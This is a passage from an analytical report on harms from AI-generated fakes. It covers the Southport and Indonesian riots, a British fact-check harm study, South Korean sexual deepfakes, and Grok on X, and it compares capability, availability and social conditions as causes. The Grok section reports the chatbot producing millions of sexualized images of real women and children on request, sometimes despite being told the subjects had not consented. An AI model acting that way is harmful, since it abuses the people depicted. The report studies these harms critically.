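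How much damage this does is unknown. The reports describe many dismissive comments but do not estimate what share of viewers doubted the real footage. Establishing a consequence would require showing that an investigation stalled, aid did not arrive or a government escaped blame because people thought the evidence was fake.

### Harm that researchers cannot see

Harm from AI misuse can go unrecorded in war. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* acknowledges that its researchers could not fully follow WhatsApp and Telegram, that some posts had disappeared, and that they worked mainly in English and Urdu. The study did not try to measure the effect on public opinion. Armies also keep their decisions secret, and a commander who acted on a fake has good reason not to admit it.

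This is a good reason not to conclude that wartime fakes are harmless, especially in Sudan, where fakes faced the fewest checks and researchers had the least access. As with the election counts, the documented cases will make fakes look least harmful in the places that are hardest to study.

But the reply does not help the capability view much. In war, the effects of rumors, old footage and false news reports are as hard to detect as those of AI video, so the difficulty of detecting harm is no reason to think that AI causes a large share of it. Some consequences would also be hard to conceal. If the Zelensky video had led a brigade to surrender, Russia would have advertised it. The war in Ukraine is also among the most closely watched in history, and the far better fakes of 2025 have had no more visible effect on the fighting than the crude Zelensky video did.

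The effects of AI misuse on civilians are easier to investigate than those on armies. Aid workers and human rights groups already interview people who have fled Sudan about why they left. They could also ask which recordings or messages people heard or read before leaving, who sent them, and whether anyone in the family acted on them.

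## Riots in Britain and Indonesia

Riots are easier to investigate than wars, because police arrest many of the people involved and can ask why they came. In Britain, false claims about a murderer circulated before riots in the summer of 2024. In Indonesia, a manipulated video of the finance minister circulated before a mob looted her house in August 2025. Both cases resemble what people in India feared, that fakes would set off communal violence.

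### A false name after the Southport murders

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in a knife attack in Southport, in northwest England. Within hours, people claimed online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker named "Ali Al-Shakati", according to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The killer was in fact born in Cardiff.

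*An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, by the official police inspectorate, HMICFRS, describes how the claim spread. Somebody wrote on LinkedIn that a "migrant" was responsible. Only a few hundred people saw the post before it came down, but copies on other sites had more than two million views within a few hours. At 5:51 p.m. Channel3Now, a website based in Pakistan, posted on X that the suspect had arrived by small boat in 2023, and gave a false name. That post received nearly two million views. By 3 p.m. the next day, 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the false name.

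Inventing a name requires no AI. Recommendation systems helped spread the name, as they did Georgescu's videos in Romania. X listed it under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok suggested it to people searching for something else. False or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million impressions on X by August 9. The committee also reports that people saw the name 420,000 times across all social media, but that figure must be too low if a single post containing the name had nearly two million views.

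The police could not publish the suspect's identity because a 1933 law protects children in criminal cases. They announced that evening that he was born in Cardiff, and said the next day that the name was wrong. *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder* (Jacques, 2025) reports that the Home Affairs Committee, another group of MPs, found that the lack of information let disinformation flourish. As in Slovakia, a rule made before social media existed restricted the people who knew the truth but did little to stop the rumor.

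### What the inquiries blamed

Violence broke out in Southport the next day, and some of the crowd attacked a mosque. The violence then spread to many other towns. Rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers, according to the BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*. By January 2025 police had made 1,804 arrests.

HMICFRS concluded that no single factor caused the riots. It named deprivation, austerity, migration policy and declining trust in the police among the main reasons, and treated the murders as the trigger. But it called online posts "a main cause" of how serious the riots became. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further, finding that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". The committee had set out to investigate social media, so it heard much more about platforms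 than about poverty. Neither inquiry estimated how large the riots would have been without the posts.

Accounts differ on why people took part. On August 4, the police lead for public order said many of them were responding directly to what they had read online. The Children's Commissioner for England later spoke to children involved in the riots, who described curiosity, the thrill of the moment and distrust of the police. She concluded that their accounts did not support blaming online misinformation. Children made up only 8 percent of those arrested, and a child in trouble with the law has reason to say they acted on impulse. The police could have learned more about motives, but HMICFRS found that many forces did not hold intelligence interviews with the people they arrested.

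The riots were concentrated in poor areas, according to a Big Issue article that HMICFRS cites, even though people could read the same posts anywhere in Britain. This supports the conditions view, although poor areas may differ in other ways, such as how many asylum seekers the government houses there. Local policing may also have mattered. Essex Police set up a misinformation desk, which identified up to 35 rumored protests as false and told residents. The force thinks this helped it avoid serious disorder, but Essex might have stayed calm anyway.

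Deprivation cannot explain why the riots started that week, because it had hardly changed since the week before. The murders explain the timing, and the false claim about the killer's identity helps explain why the crowd chose a mosque. England also had widespread riots in 2011, long before AI could generate realistic images, and HMICFRS notes that social media overwhelmed the police then too.

Britain's riots fit poorly with country rankings like the one by Humprecht and colleagues, which put Britain in the resilient group. Conditions in particular towns seem to have predicted the riots better than national averages did.

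### What AI images added

Less than three hours after the attack, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated picture of bearded men in Muslim dress, one waving a knife, behind a crying child outside parliament. It had 900,000 views by August 2, according to *Far right How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence* (Quinn and Milmo, 2024). The picture could stir up anger without being evidence of anything, even among people who did not believe it was a photograph.

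In *The X factor*, Buarque (2026) studied every post that two verified X accounts made between July 4 and August 4, 2024. One belonged to a far-right British party. The other was among the first to share false information about the attacker and used AI to make anti-Muslim pictures. Its 39 AI-made posts illustrating racist conspiracy theories averaged nearly three times the views and engagement of other content. After the murders, the pictures shifted from showing Muslim men as predators to showing white British heroes fighting migrants.

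Buarque concludes that X's algorithms amplified such content and likely fuelled the riots. The comparison cannot show how much of the extra attention was due to AI, because the AI pictures also carried the most inflammatory messages. An ordinary drawing of the same scene might have received as much attention, though the account could not have produced so many as easily. The most popular picture had 11 million views in October 2024, two months after the riots, and many of those views may have come too late to influence them. The study also tracks accounts, not rioters, so it does not show whether anyone who saw the pictures joined in.

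X did little to correct false or hateful posts at the time. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cites a check of 1,060 posts from five accounts that shared misleading or harmful content. Only 0.1 percent of the posts, about one, carried a Community Note.

### The Sri Mulyani video

Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, spoke at a technology convention in Bandung on August 7, 2025. In a video that then went viral, she seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. On August 19 she denied having said so and called the video "a result of deepfake", according to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025). But she also said that somebody had made it by splicing together clips of her speech. ANTARA, the Indonesian news agency, reported that a ministry spokesman also called it both a deepfake and an edited excerpt.

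Splicing real clips doesn't require AI, so the video was a cheap fake unless the editor also altered her face or voice. The OECD's AI incident monitor nevertheless lists it under the title *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation* (2025), with a machine-written summary that describes it as fabricated with AI deepfake technology. A count of AI incidents can therefore include a case because an official used the word "deepfake".

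The video distorted Sri Mulyani's real position. She had questioned whether the state budget should be the only source of teachers' salaries, which also angered people, according to Asia News Network's *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials’ homes as unrest escalates*. APSN (2025) reports that she had also compared taxes to alms. VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* accepts that the quotation was a hoax but argues that the government does regard teachers as a burden. The denial changed little for readers who agreed, which fits Simon and Altay's argument that people accept false stories that match what they already think.

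### Did the looters act on the video?

The protests in late August were about financial perks for members of parliament. They grew after a police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a motorcycle taxi driver, during one of the rallies, according to AFP's *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows* (2025). In the early hours of August 31, mobs twice looted the house of the finance minister, Sri Mulyani, near Jakarta. The family was away, and witnesses said the looters did not live in the area, according to The Jakarta Post's *‘Please respect my privacy’* (2025).

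None of these reports shows that looters acted on the video. The looting came 12 days after the minister's denial. Crowds had already looted the homes of three members of parliament, Ahmad Sahroni, Eko Patrio and Uya Kuya, so they did not need a video about teachers to think of attacking a politician's house. Republika (2025) quotes one looter, "Steady looting tonight", which suggests no motive beyond theft. In Republika's *Eyewitness Horror Story* (2025), an eyewitness described knives and drones, so some looters may have planned the raid.

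The video may still have made the minister a target. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* argues that it caused indignation about two weeks before the protests peaked, and that Affan's death then brought the online anger onto the streets. The article also discusses an old clip of Uya Kuya dancing, reposted with a caption implying that he was mocking people who considered three million rupiah a day a lot of money. Looters took belongings from both him and the minister, so if false videos helped them choose their victims, an old clip with a new caption worked as well as the alleged deepfake.

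To find out, police or researchers would have to ask the looters what they had seen and why they picked the house they looted. They could also check whether looters more often targeted politicians who had appeared in false videos than equally unpopular ones who had not.

The looting had political consequences, whatever its cause. Sri Mulyani reportedly considered resigning afterwards, according to APSN, and President Prabowo Subianto replaced her within days. Tempo's editorial *Problems remaining after the looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (2025) condemned the looting but argued that there was a deeper problem.

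### Grievances in both countries, AI in one

Both countries had grievances before the false content appeared, over migration and deprivation in Britain and over politicians' privileges in Indonesia. In both, real deaths came before the worst violence. It is certain that AI material circulated in Britain, but not that it did in Indonesia. Even in Britain, the claim most closely linked to the violence was a few words of text. The evidence linking false content to violence is stronger for Britain, because the falsehood identified the killer as a Muslim and a crowd attacked a mosque the next day.

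These cases therefore count against the capability view, at least for the tools of 2024 and 2025. They are weaker evidence of how often false content leads to violence, since both are well known only because violence followed. To estimate that risk, researchers need a sample of fakes chosen without regard to whether violence followed.

### How a British study scores 112 fakes

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) provides such a sample. It covers 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI had made or altered, or might have. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. AI cases made up 24 percent of Full Fact's output in this period, up from 8 percent a year earlier. As in Bangladesh, the share of fakes made with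 AI rose as the tools improved.

The team scored each item with a harm-risk model that Cunliffe-Jones developed from 250 earlier examples of false information. The scorers collect evidence on 14 points, such as the size of the audience and how people replied, and use it to answer four questions in order. They rate an item that fails any question as having little or no potential for a specific harm.

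| Question | Items that failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give people a substantially false picture? | 17 | Image of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in custody |
| Could acting on it cause a listed harm? | 19 | Sports car untouched by the Los Angeles fires |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | Cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognized as fake |
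| Are believers able and motivated to act? | 6 | Hurricane Melissa, believed mostly by people outside its path |

The remaining 46 items, or 41 percent, had what the researchers call "substantive potential" to cause or contribute to harm. They fall into eight fields:

- social unrest and vigilante violence
- abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or way of life
- financial loss from scams
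- damage to health
- less trust in the police and courts
- attitudes that weaken climate policy
- belief in harmful conspiracy theories
- shifts in social and political attitudes

Only two of the 112 items fell into the first field, the only one that covers unrest. One was an image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, an incident that never happened. Elon Musk shared the image, which had more than 1.7 million views. The other item showed British "vigilantes" slashing migrants' boats, and the researchers thought people could use it to justify real attacks.

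A positive score means that the conditions for a harm were present. The researchers say that proving the harm occurred would take further work, and they do not trace any riot or attack to either image. The model also requires earlier research showing that similar claims contributed to similar harm. This is a sensible safeguard against alarmism, but it means the score rests on the assumption that AI fakes work like older falsehoods and cannot show whether AI makes them more harmful. The study has no comparison group of fakes made without AI.

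The sample also probably overstates the share of AI fakes with potential for harm, because fact-checkers choose claims that are widespread or potentially damaging. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison warned that different people could apply the model inconsistently, so the team had its scores reviewed.

Popularity was a poor guide to risk. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for harm. The model's questions are mostly about the audience and the subject, and realism mainly affects whether people believe a fake. Better tools might therefore have made some of the 24 disbelieved items dangerous. Even if all 24 had become convincing and passed the last question, the number with potential for harm would have risen from 46 to 70, and the other 42 would have stayed harmless however realistic they were.

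## Sexual deepfakes in South Korea and on Grok

Cunliffe-Jones's model gives a low harm rating to any fake that too few people believe, but a sexual deepfake can do lasting damage even if few people believe it. Sexual deepfakes are also the strongest evidence against the view that social conditions predict harm better than model capability does. South Korea has capable police and courts, but its cases multiplied within a year. On X, people used Grok to make millions of sexualized images in nine days, too short a time for trust, polarization or law to change much.

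### South Korean police figures

The table shows how many sexual deepfake cases South Korean police recorded and what share of the suspects were teenagers. The case numbers come from The Korea Times (2024) for 2021 to 2023, OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) for early 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* for the following autumn, and The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) for the last period. The Star's *Police* (2024) gives the teenage shares up to July 2024.

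| Period | Cases | Cases per day | Teenage suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 2022 | 160 | 0.4 | 61% |
| 2023 | 180 | 0.5 | 76% |
| January to July 2024 | 297 | 1.4 | 74% |
| Late August to November 2024 | 649 | 7.0 | 81% (since January) |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 4.3 | nearly 62% |

The Asia Business Daily gives 649 as the total for January to November 2024. That figure must count only from the start of a police crackdown in late August, because police already had 921 reports by October 14, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*.

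Image generators improved greatly in 2022 and 2023, but the number of cases rose only from 160 to 180. In the first seven months of 2024, police recorded cases at nearly three times the 2023 rate. The subject became a national scandal only in August, so publicity explains little of this first rise. Cheap tools probably explain more of it. By August 21, nearly 227,000 people had joined a Telegram chatroom that sold fake nude images for 49 cents each and gave away the first two. Customers needed no skill, and a child could buy the images with pocket money.

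That month, the public learned of Telegram rooms whose members shared explicit deepfakes of people they knew. Six in ten victims of such crimes were minors, and most suspects were of school age. After the crackdown began, reports rose from an average of 1.85 a day to 6.98. Deepfake tools did not improve that quickly, so many victims who had kept quiet must have come forward, which means the later figures partly measure willingness to report.

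The state's victim support center also recorded a rise in reports of manipulated images, from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea digital sex crimes soar*. People in their teens and twenties made up 92.6 percent of the victims.

In September 2024, South Korea's parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison, and raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven. Courts had been lenient until then. Of 87 people indicted for deepfake crimes since 2021, fewer than a third went to prison, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*.

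Over the next year, police recorded fewer cases per day than in the autumn of 2024. Either the law and the arrests deterred people, or victims stopped reporting as news coverage declined. The number of videos does not seem to have fallen. By August 2026, the media regulator had more than 17,000 sexual deepfake videos up for review, already more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

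### Millions of images in nine days

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok's public account on X. It was free within daily limits, and the edited picture appeared in the same public thread as the request. On December 31, Elon Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account published 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many were pictures of real women and children whom other users had asked Grok to undress.

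Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualized. The Times ran two AI models over the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics, a European research group, collected most of its sample before Musk's post and describes the sample in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

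| Group | Images examined | Dates | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% sexualized images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 – January 8 | 65% sexualized images of men, women or children | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire | None |

The estimates differ partly because CCDH counted everyone and the Times counted only women. CCDH's definition also includes anyone in swimwear. Its estimate that Grok made over 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 such images in its sample, and with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

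None of the three groups could check whether the people shown had consented, but a later study suggests that few had. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 1,526 conversations in which Grok produced a sexualized image on request. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of them.

For comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The lowest estimate for Grok is about 40 times that number in nine days, though it counts still images, which take less work to make than videos.

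### What changed in December

People could make fake sexual images long before 2025. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trace their history from darkroom composites to Photoshop. As early as May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women publicly on X, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind these images.

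The difference in December was availability. The editing tool was free, had few safeguards, and was built into an app that hundreds of millions of people already used. AI Forensics found that users got these images with simple requests and did not need to circumvent anything. Distribution was also instant. Fontana and colleagues point out that making a sexual deepfake and publishing it used to be separate acts, each requiring its own effort, and that Grok merged them. Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that AI does little to make fakes easier to distribute therefore does not apply to Grok on X.

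Anyone on X could already use the feature before the surge began on December 31, so availability does not explain the timing. About half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire even before most of the surge. That day, more people learned about the feature and saw the platform's owner treat it as a joke. The surge fits neither of the two main views neatly, because the model was no better than a week earlier and the societies in which people used it were the same.

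### After the restrictions

Around January 9, X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced technical blocks against putting real people in revealing clothing. Little besides the feature changed over those days, so the period is a good test of whether availability affects harm.

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10 percent by January 13 and 14. Even if Grok had kept posting as many pictures in total, that change would have cut the number of such images by more than four-fifths. Most of the drop came before X announced the technical blocks, so the paywall or some unannounced safeguard probably caused it. Some users may also have lost interest, or feared prosecution after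 Musk warned on January 3 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

The abuse continued after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, and about 3 percent of those in which Grok made an image contained a sexualized image that a user had explicitly requested. This figure can't be compared with the January ones, which used broader definitions, and the study has no data from before the restrictions. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, as one would expect if a paywall puts off casual users more than determined ones, but nobody has published similar figures for January.

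The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from these and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Nobody knows how many people moved from X to the app. Reuters journalists later found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when told the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

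Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a case in which removing one source of sexual deepfakes did not reduce the total. In late April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The forum MrDeepfakes closed within a week. The researchers compared sexual deepfakes on three other forums with other kinds of pornography on the same sites, to estimate what would have happened without these events. Posts and requests for deepfakes rose on all three. On one forum the rise began before the House vote, so the closure cannot have caused all of it. The study ended in September 2025, months before the law required platforms to remove such images.

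People who visited MrDeepfakes were looking for sexual deepfakes and could find another forum. Many of those who used Grok to make them in January probably would never have looked for such a tool, so making Grok slightly harder to use was enough to stop them. Restricting availability therefore seems to work best against casual abuse, which made up most of the volume on X.

### Harm when nobody believes the image

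On X, the request usually appeared directly above the picture, so anyone who saw the thread could tell that the picture was fake. The women in the pictures objected anyway. Conger and colleagues quote one who demanded that a user delete an image because "I didn't give you my permission". A label saying "made with AI" would not have addressed her complaint, which was about consent.

Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse. The interviewees described broken relationships, isolation and a feeling that their existence was under threat. The interviews covered intimate images in general, so they cannot show that a fake harms the victim as much as a real photograph. But the humiliation comes from other people looking at a sexual picture of the victim, and sometimes from knowing that a classmate or colleague wanted one. Sexual deepfakes also harm people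 who have never been targeted. A 17-year-old South Korean student told ABC News that she was scared to live as a woman in her country, and she had removed all her photos from Instagram.

Simon and Altay's argument about elections assumes that a fake must persuade somebody to do harm. Sexual deepfakes can do harm even if nobody believes them, so limited demand for false beliefs does not limit the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that existing supply already meets demand also fails here, because someone who wants to humiliate a particular classmate cannot find a sexual picture of her until somebody makes one. For almost every private person, no such picture existed, so a cheap tool adds new harm.

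Realism may still make the harm worse, because the victim can lose a job or a home if an employer or parent believes the image, and blackmailers can use it. But the basic harm doesn't require a better model, which is another reason to separate capability from availability.

### How much social conditions still matter

Social conditions are a good predictor of who becomes a victim. In the conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied, 81 percent of the people shown were feminine-presenting, and AI Forensics found that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire were women. At least 23 percent were private individuals, although the software that sorted people by role was right only about half the time. The same free feature could have produced as many pictures of men, so the imbalance comes from the users.

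South Korea is deeply divided over gender roles, workplace discrimination and men's compulsory military service. Security Hero, an American security company, estimated in 2023 that 53 percent of the people in deepfake pornography online were South Korean. Many of them were singers and actresses with fans abroad, so the figure reflects foreign demand as much as conditions in South Korea. The divisions may explain why boys used a cheap tool against girls they knew, but they already existed in 2022, when police recorded 160 cases, so they do not explain why cases multiplied in 2024.

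Institutions affect how long the harm lasts and whether anyone is held accountable for it. Fontana and colleagues recount that researchers tested X's reporting system before the Grok episode and found that the company quickly removed images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15.

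South Korean police depend on companies abroad for data. They sent 26,697 requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to 58 percent, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). About 15 percent of the suspects police had caught by October 2024 were too young to prosecute, so longer sentences could not deter them. The crackdown also did not stop everyone who knew the law. In September 2026, police arrested a serving officer in Seoul who had allegedly spent more than two years making over 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew, according to Jung's *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026).

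Governments responded to Grok at different speeds. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it on January 12. On the same day, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it began considering whether X had broken the law, and it must let the company respond before making a final decision. French and Californian authorities opened investigations in January, and the European Commission followed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over explicit deepfakes of her, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle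 (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

Political pressure probably helped bring about the January restrictions, since several governments had started investigating before X introduced the paywall. Strong institutions can therefore reduce harm by forcing a company to make a tool less available. But X changed the feature for users everywhere, so women in countries with no law against deepfakes gained much the same protection as women in Britain, whom British law had not protected during the nine days before the change.

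## What the cases show when set side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that nobody has measured the damage or traced it to AI fakes, and "volume" means the number of fakes made or seen. The last column shows which view the evidence favors, even if only slightly.

| Case | Tools | Availability | Social conditions | Fakes seen | Damage documented | View favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2023 election | Convincing voice clones | Cheap | Low trust, media silence before the vote | One audio clip | Unknown | Neither |
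| Romania, 2024 election | Voice clones, realistic images | Cheap | Low trust, economic downturn | Little documented AI | Election annulled; effect on votes unknown | Conditions |
| Britain, 2024 election | Voice clones, realistic images | Cheap | High resilience | 16 viral cases | Harassment of candidates; no effect on the result found | Neither |
| Taiwan, 2024 election | Fluent text, voice clones | Cheap | Pressure from China, active fact-checkers | Few deceptive deepfakes, many AI-varied posts | Unknown | Capability |
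| India, 2024 election | Voice clones, dubbing | Cheap | Religious division, fear of prosecution | 30 to 62 recorded cases | Unknown | Conditions |
| Pakistan, 2024 election | Voice clones | Cheap | Censorship, jailed opposition leader | One authorized speech | None; AI eased the effect of censorship | Both |
| Bangladesh, 2024 and 2026 | Weaker video, then lifelike video | Limited, then cheap | Weak police, unenforced ban | 3 debunked AI videos, then about 44 | Sexual abuse and threats; effect on votes unknown | Capability for volume, conditions for damage |
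| United States, 2024 and 2026 | Voice clones, then realistic video | Cheap, then cheaper | High polarization throughout | AI advertising worth under $50,000, then $187 million | Unknown | Capability for volume |
| Scams in four rich countries, 2021–2025 | Improving chatbots and voice clones | Similar in all four | Different duties on banks, telephone companies and platforms | AI in 2.2% of FBI complaints in 2025 | Losses per person nearly tripled in the US and fell slightly in Britain; AI's share unknown | Conditions |
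| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | Fabricated video meeting | Within a gang's reach | Capable police, weak payment checks in the firm | One call | $25 million | Capability |
| Scam compounds in Southeast Asia | Chatbots, face swaps | Sold on Telegram | Civil war, corruption, forced labor | Unknown | Profits just under $40 billion a year; AI's share unknown | Conditions |
| Ukraine, 2022 and 2025 | Crude video, then lifelike video | Hackers, then anyone | War, but a government able to reply | One deepfake, then dozens of clips | Unknown | Capability for volume |
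| Sudan, 2023–2024 | Voice conversion | Cheap | Civil war, few working newsrooms | Several recordings | Unknown | Neither |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Realistic images, altered video | Cheap | Hostility, careless newsrooms | Fewer AI fakes than old footage | Sexualized videos of women; effect on the fighting unknown | Conditions |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Realistic video, then better video | Anyone | War, distrust of officials | Over 100 million views for the top three, then hundreds of millions in total | Unknown | Capability for volume |
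| Southport riots, 2024 | Realistic images | Cheap | Deprivation, distrust of police | AI images, but the false name was plain text | Riots and 1,804 arrests; AI's part unknown | Conditions |
| Indonesia, 2025 | Realistic video | Cheap | Anger at politicians' privileges | One edited video, perhaps without AI | Looting; link to the video unknown | Conditions |
| South Korea, 2021–2025 | Fake nudes from ordinary photographs | 49 cents an image by 2024 | Conflict over gender, capable police | 156 police cases in 2021, 1,553 in the year to October 2025 | The same cases, since the image is the abuse | Availability |
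| Grok on X, 2025–2026 | Editing of real photographs | Free, then paid | Almost unchanged over the period | 1.8 to 3 million sexualized images in nine days | Abuse on that scale; number of victims unknown | Availability |

Fifteen of the 19 rows contain an unknown. A case with unknown damage cannot show which factor predicts damage better, though it can show why fakes became common, or that something other than AI was enough to cause the harm.

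### Why the choice of test affects the answer

Seven rows favor social conditions, and five of these describe single events. All six rows that compare the number of fakes at two or more dates favor capability or availability, at least for volume. This pattern results partly from how researchers made the comparisons.

Suppose harm equals capability times vulnerability, where vulnerability is a single number for how much a country's social conditions expose it to harm. Country A has a vulnerability of 1 and Country B a vulnerability of 4. Capability is 1 in the first year and 3 in the second.

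| | First year, capability 1 | Second year, capability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, vulnerability 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B, vulnerability 4 | 4 | 12 |

Within one year, country B has four times as much harm as the other country. Both have the same tools, so social conditions explain the whole difference in that comparison. Within one country over time, harm triples while conditions stay the same, so capability explains the whole increase in that case.

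Across all four numbers, the country predicts harm slightly better than the year, because vulnerability varies fourfold and capability only threefold. If the tools had improved fivefold, the year would be the better predictor. Which factor predicts harm better therefore depends on the places and dates compared.

Most of the evidence from 2024 compares places at about one date. IPIE, for example, covered 50 countries in a single year, when the tools improved far less than they did between 2022 and 2026. The design of such a comparison favors social conditions as the better predictor, whereas comparing a stable country before and after the tools improve favors model capability.

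Comparing places doesn't hold everything about the tools constant either, because people use them at different rates. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark, which has the highest use of generative AI in the EU, with Romania, which has the lowest. Trust in government, parliament and the legal system is also 28 to 45 percentage points higher in Denmark. If people in the vulnerable country of the example used the tools a quarter as much, harm in the first year would be 1 in both countries, and social conditions would seem not to matter.

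The scam figures come closest to covering several places and several dates. If vulnerability had stayed fixed and better tools had driven the losses, losses would have grown by the same factor everywhere. Between 2021 and 2025, losses grew 2.9-fold per person in the United States (by the FBI's count), 1.3-fold in Singapore and 1.1-fold in Australia, and authorized fraud in Britain fell by 5 percent. Either vulnerability changed, as the new duties on companies outside the United States would suggest, or AI caused too little of the loss to set the trend. The second explanation fits the small share of losses that the FBI linked to AI, although victims often cannot tell whether AI was used.

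### Volume followed availability

Corrections on X are further evidence that the number of fakes depends on the available tools. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracks how many Community Notes users wrote each month about misleading images and videos. Notes about conventionally edited media stayed fairly stable, while notes about AI-made media increased. If users had simply become keener to write notes, both kinds would have increased. Notes about images rose when OpenAI let free users generate images with GPT-4o in April 2025, and notes about videos jumped after the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out. However, companies release new tools so often that almost any jump will fall near a release.

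Availability explains the timing better than capability does. South Korean cases multiplied when fake nudes became cheap rather than when image generators first improved. Fakes also seem to have become less common after X restricted Grok and after ElevenLabs introduced its fee.

Social conditions still affected who made fakes and whom they depicted. Republicans led in AI advertising, for example, and most of the victims on X were female. Wars and elections also gave people a reason to make fakes.

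The counts of AI fakes are unreliable. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that fact-checkers increasingly rely on SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI tools put in their images, so part of the growth in recorded AI fakes comes from better detection. AI audio is still hard to identify with certainty, so cloned voices are probably undercounted.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, tracks real events. It compares the database's self-driving car incidents with the reports that California requires companies to file for every collision. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The database also has 296 deepfake incidents, with almost none before 2023 and a surge that year. After adjusting for press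 attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the researchers concluded that the real change came in March 2022. They link it to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023.

Good government may also hide incidents. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that a country was less likely to have any AI incident on record after it had put more public services online. Niu suggests that efficient administrations deal with failures before the public hears of them. The evidence is weak, since the stricter version of the test relies on six countries. If the effect is real, it makes well-run countries look safer than they are. Thin press coverage does the same for poor countries, so no simple correction would make the counts comparable.

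### Spread and belief on X

More fakes do not necessarily mean more people deceived. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most synthetic images reached small audiences and came from accounts with few followers. According to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), three of the five most widely circulated false stories in the EU in September 2026 spread without AI content.

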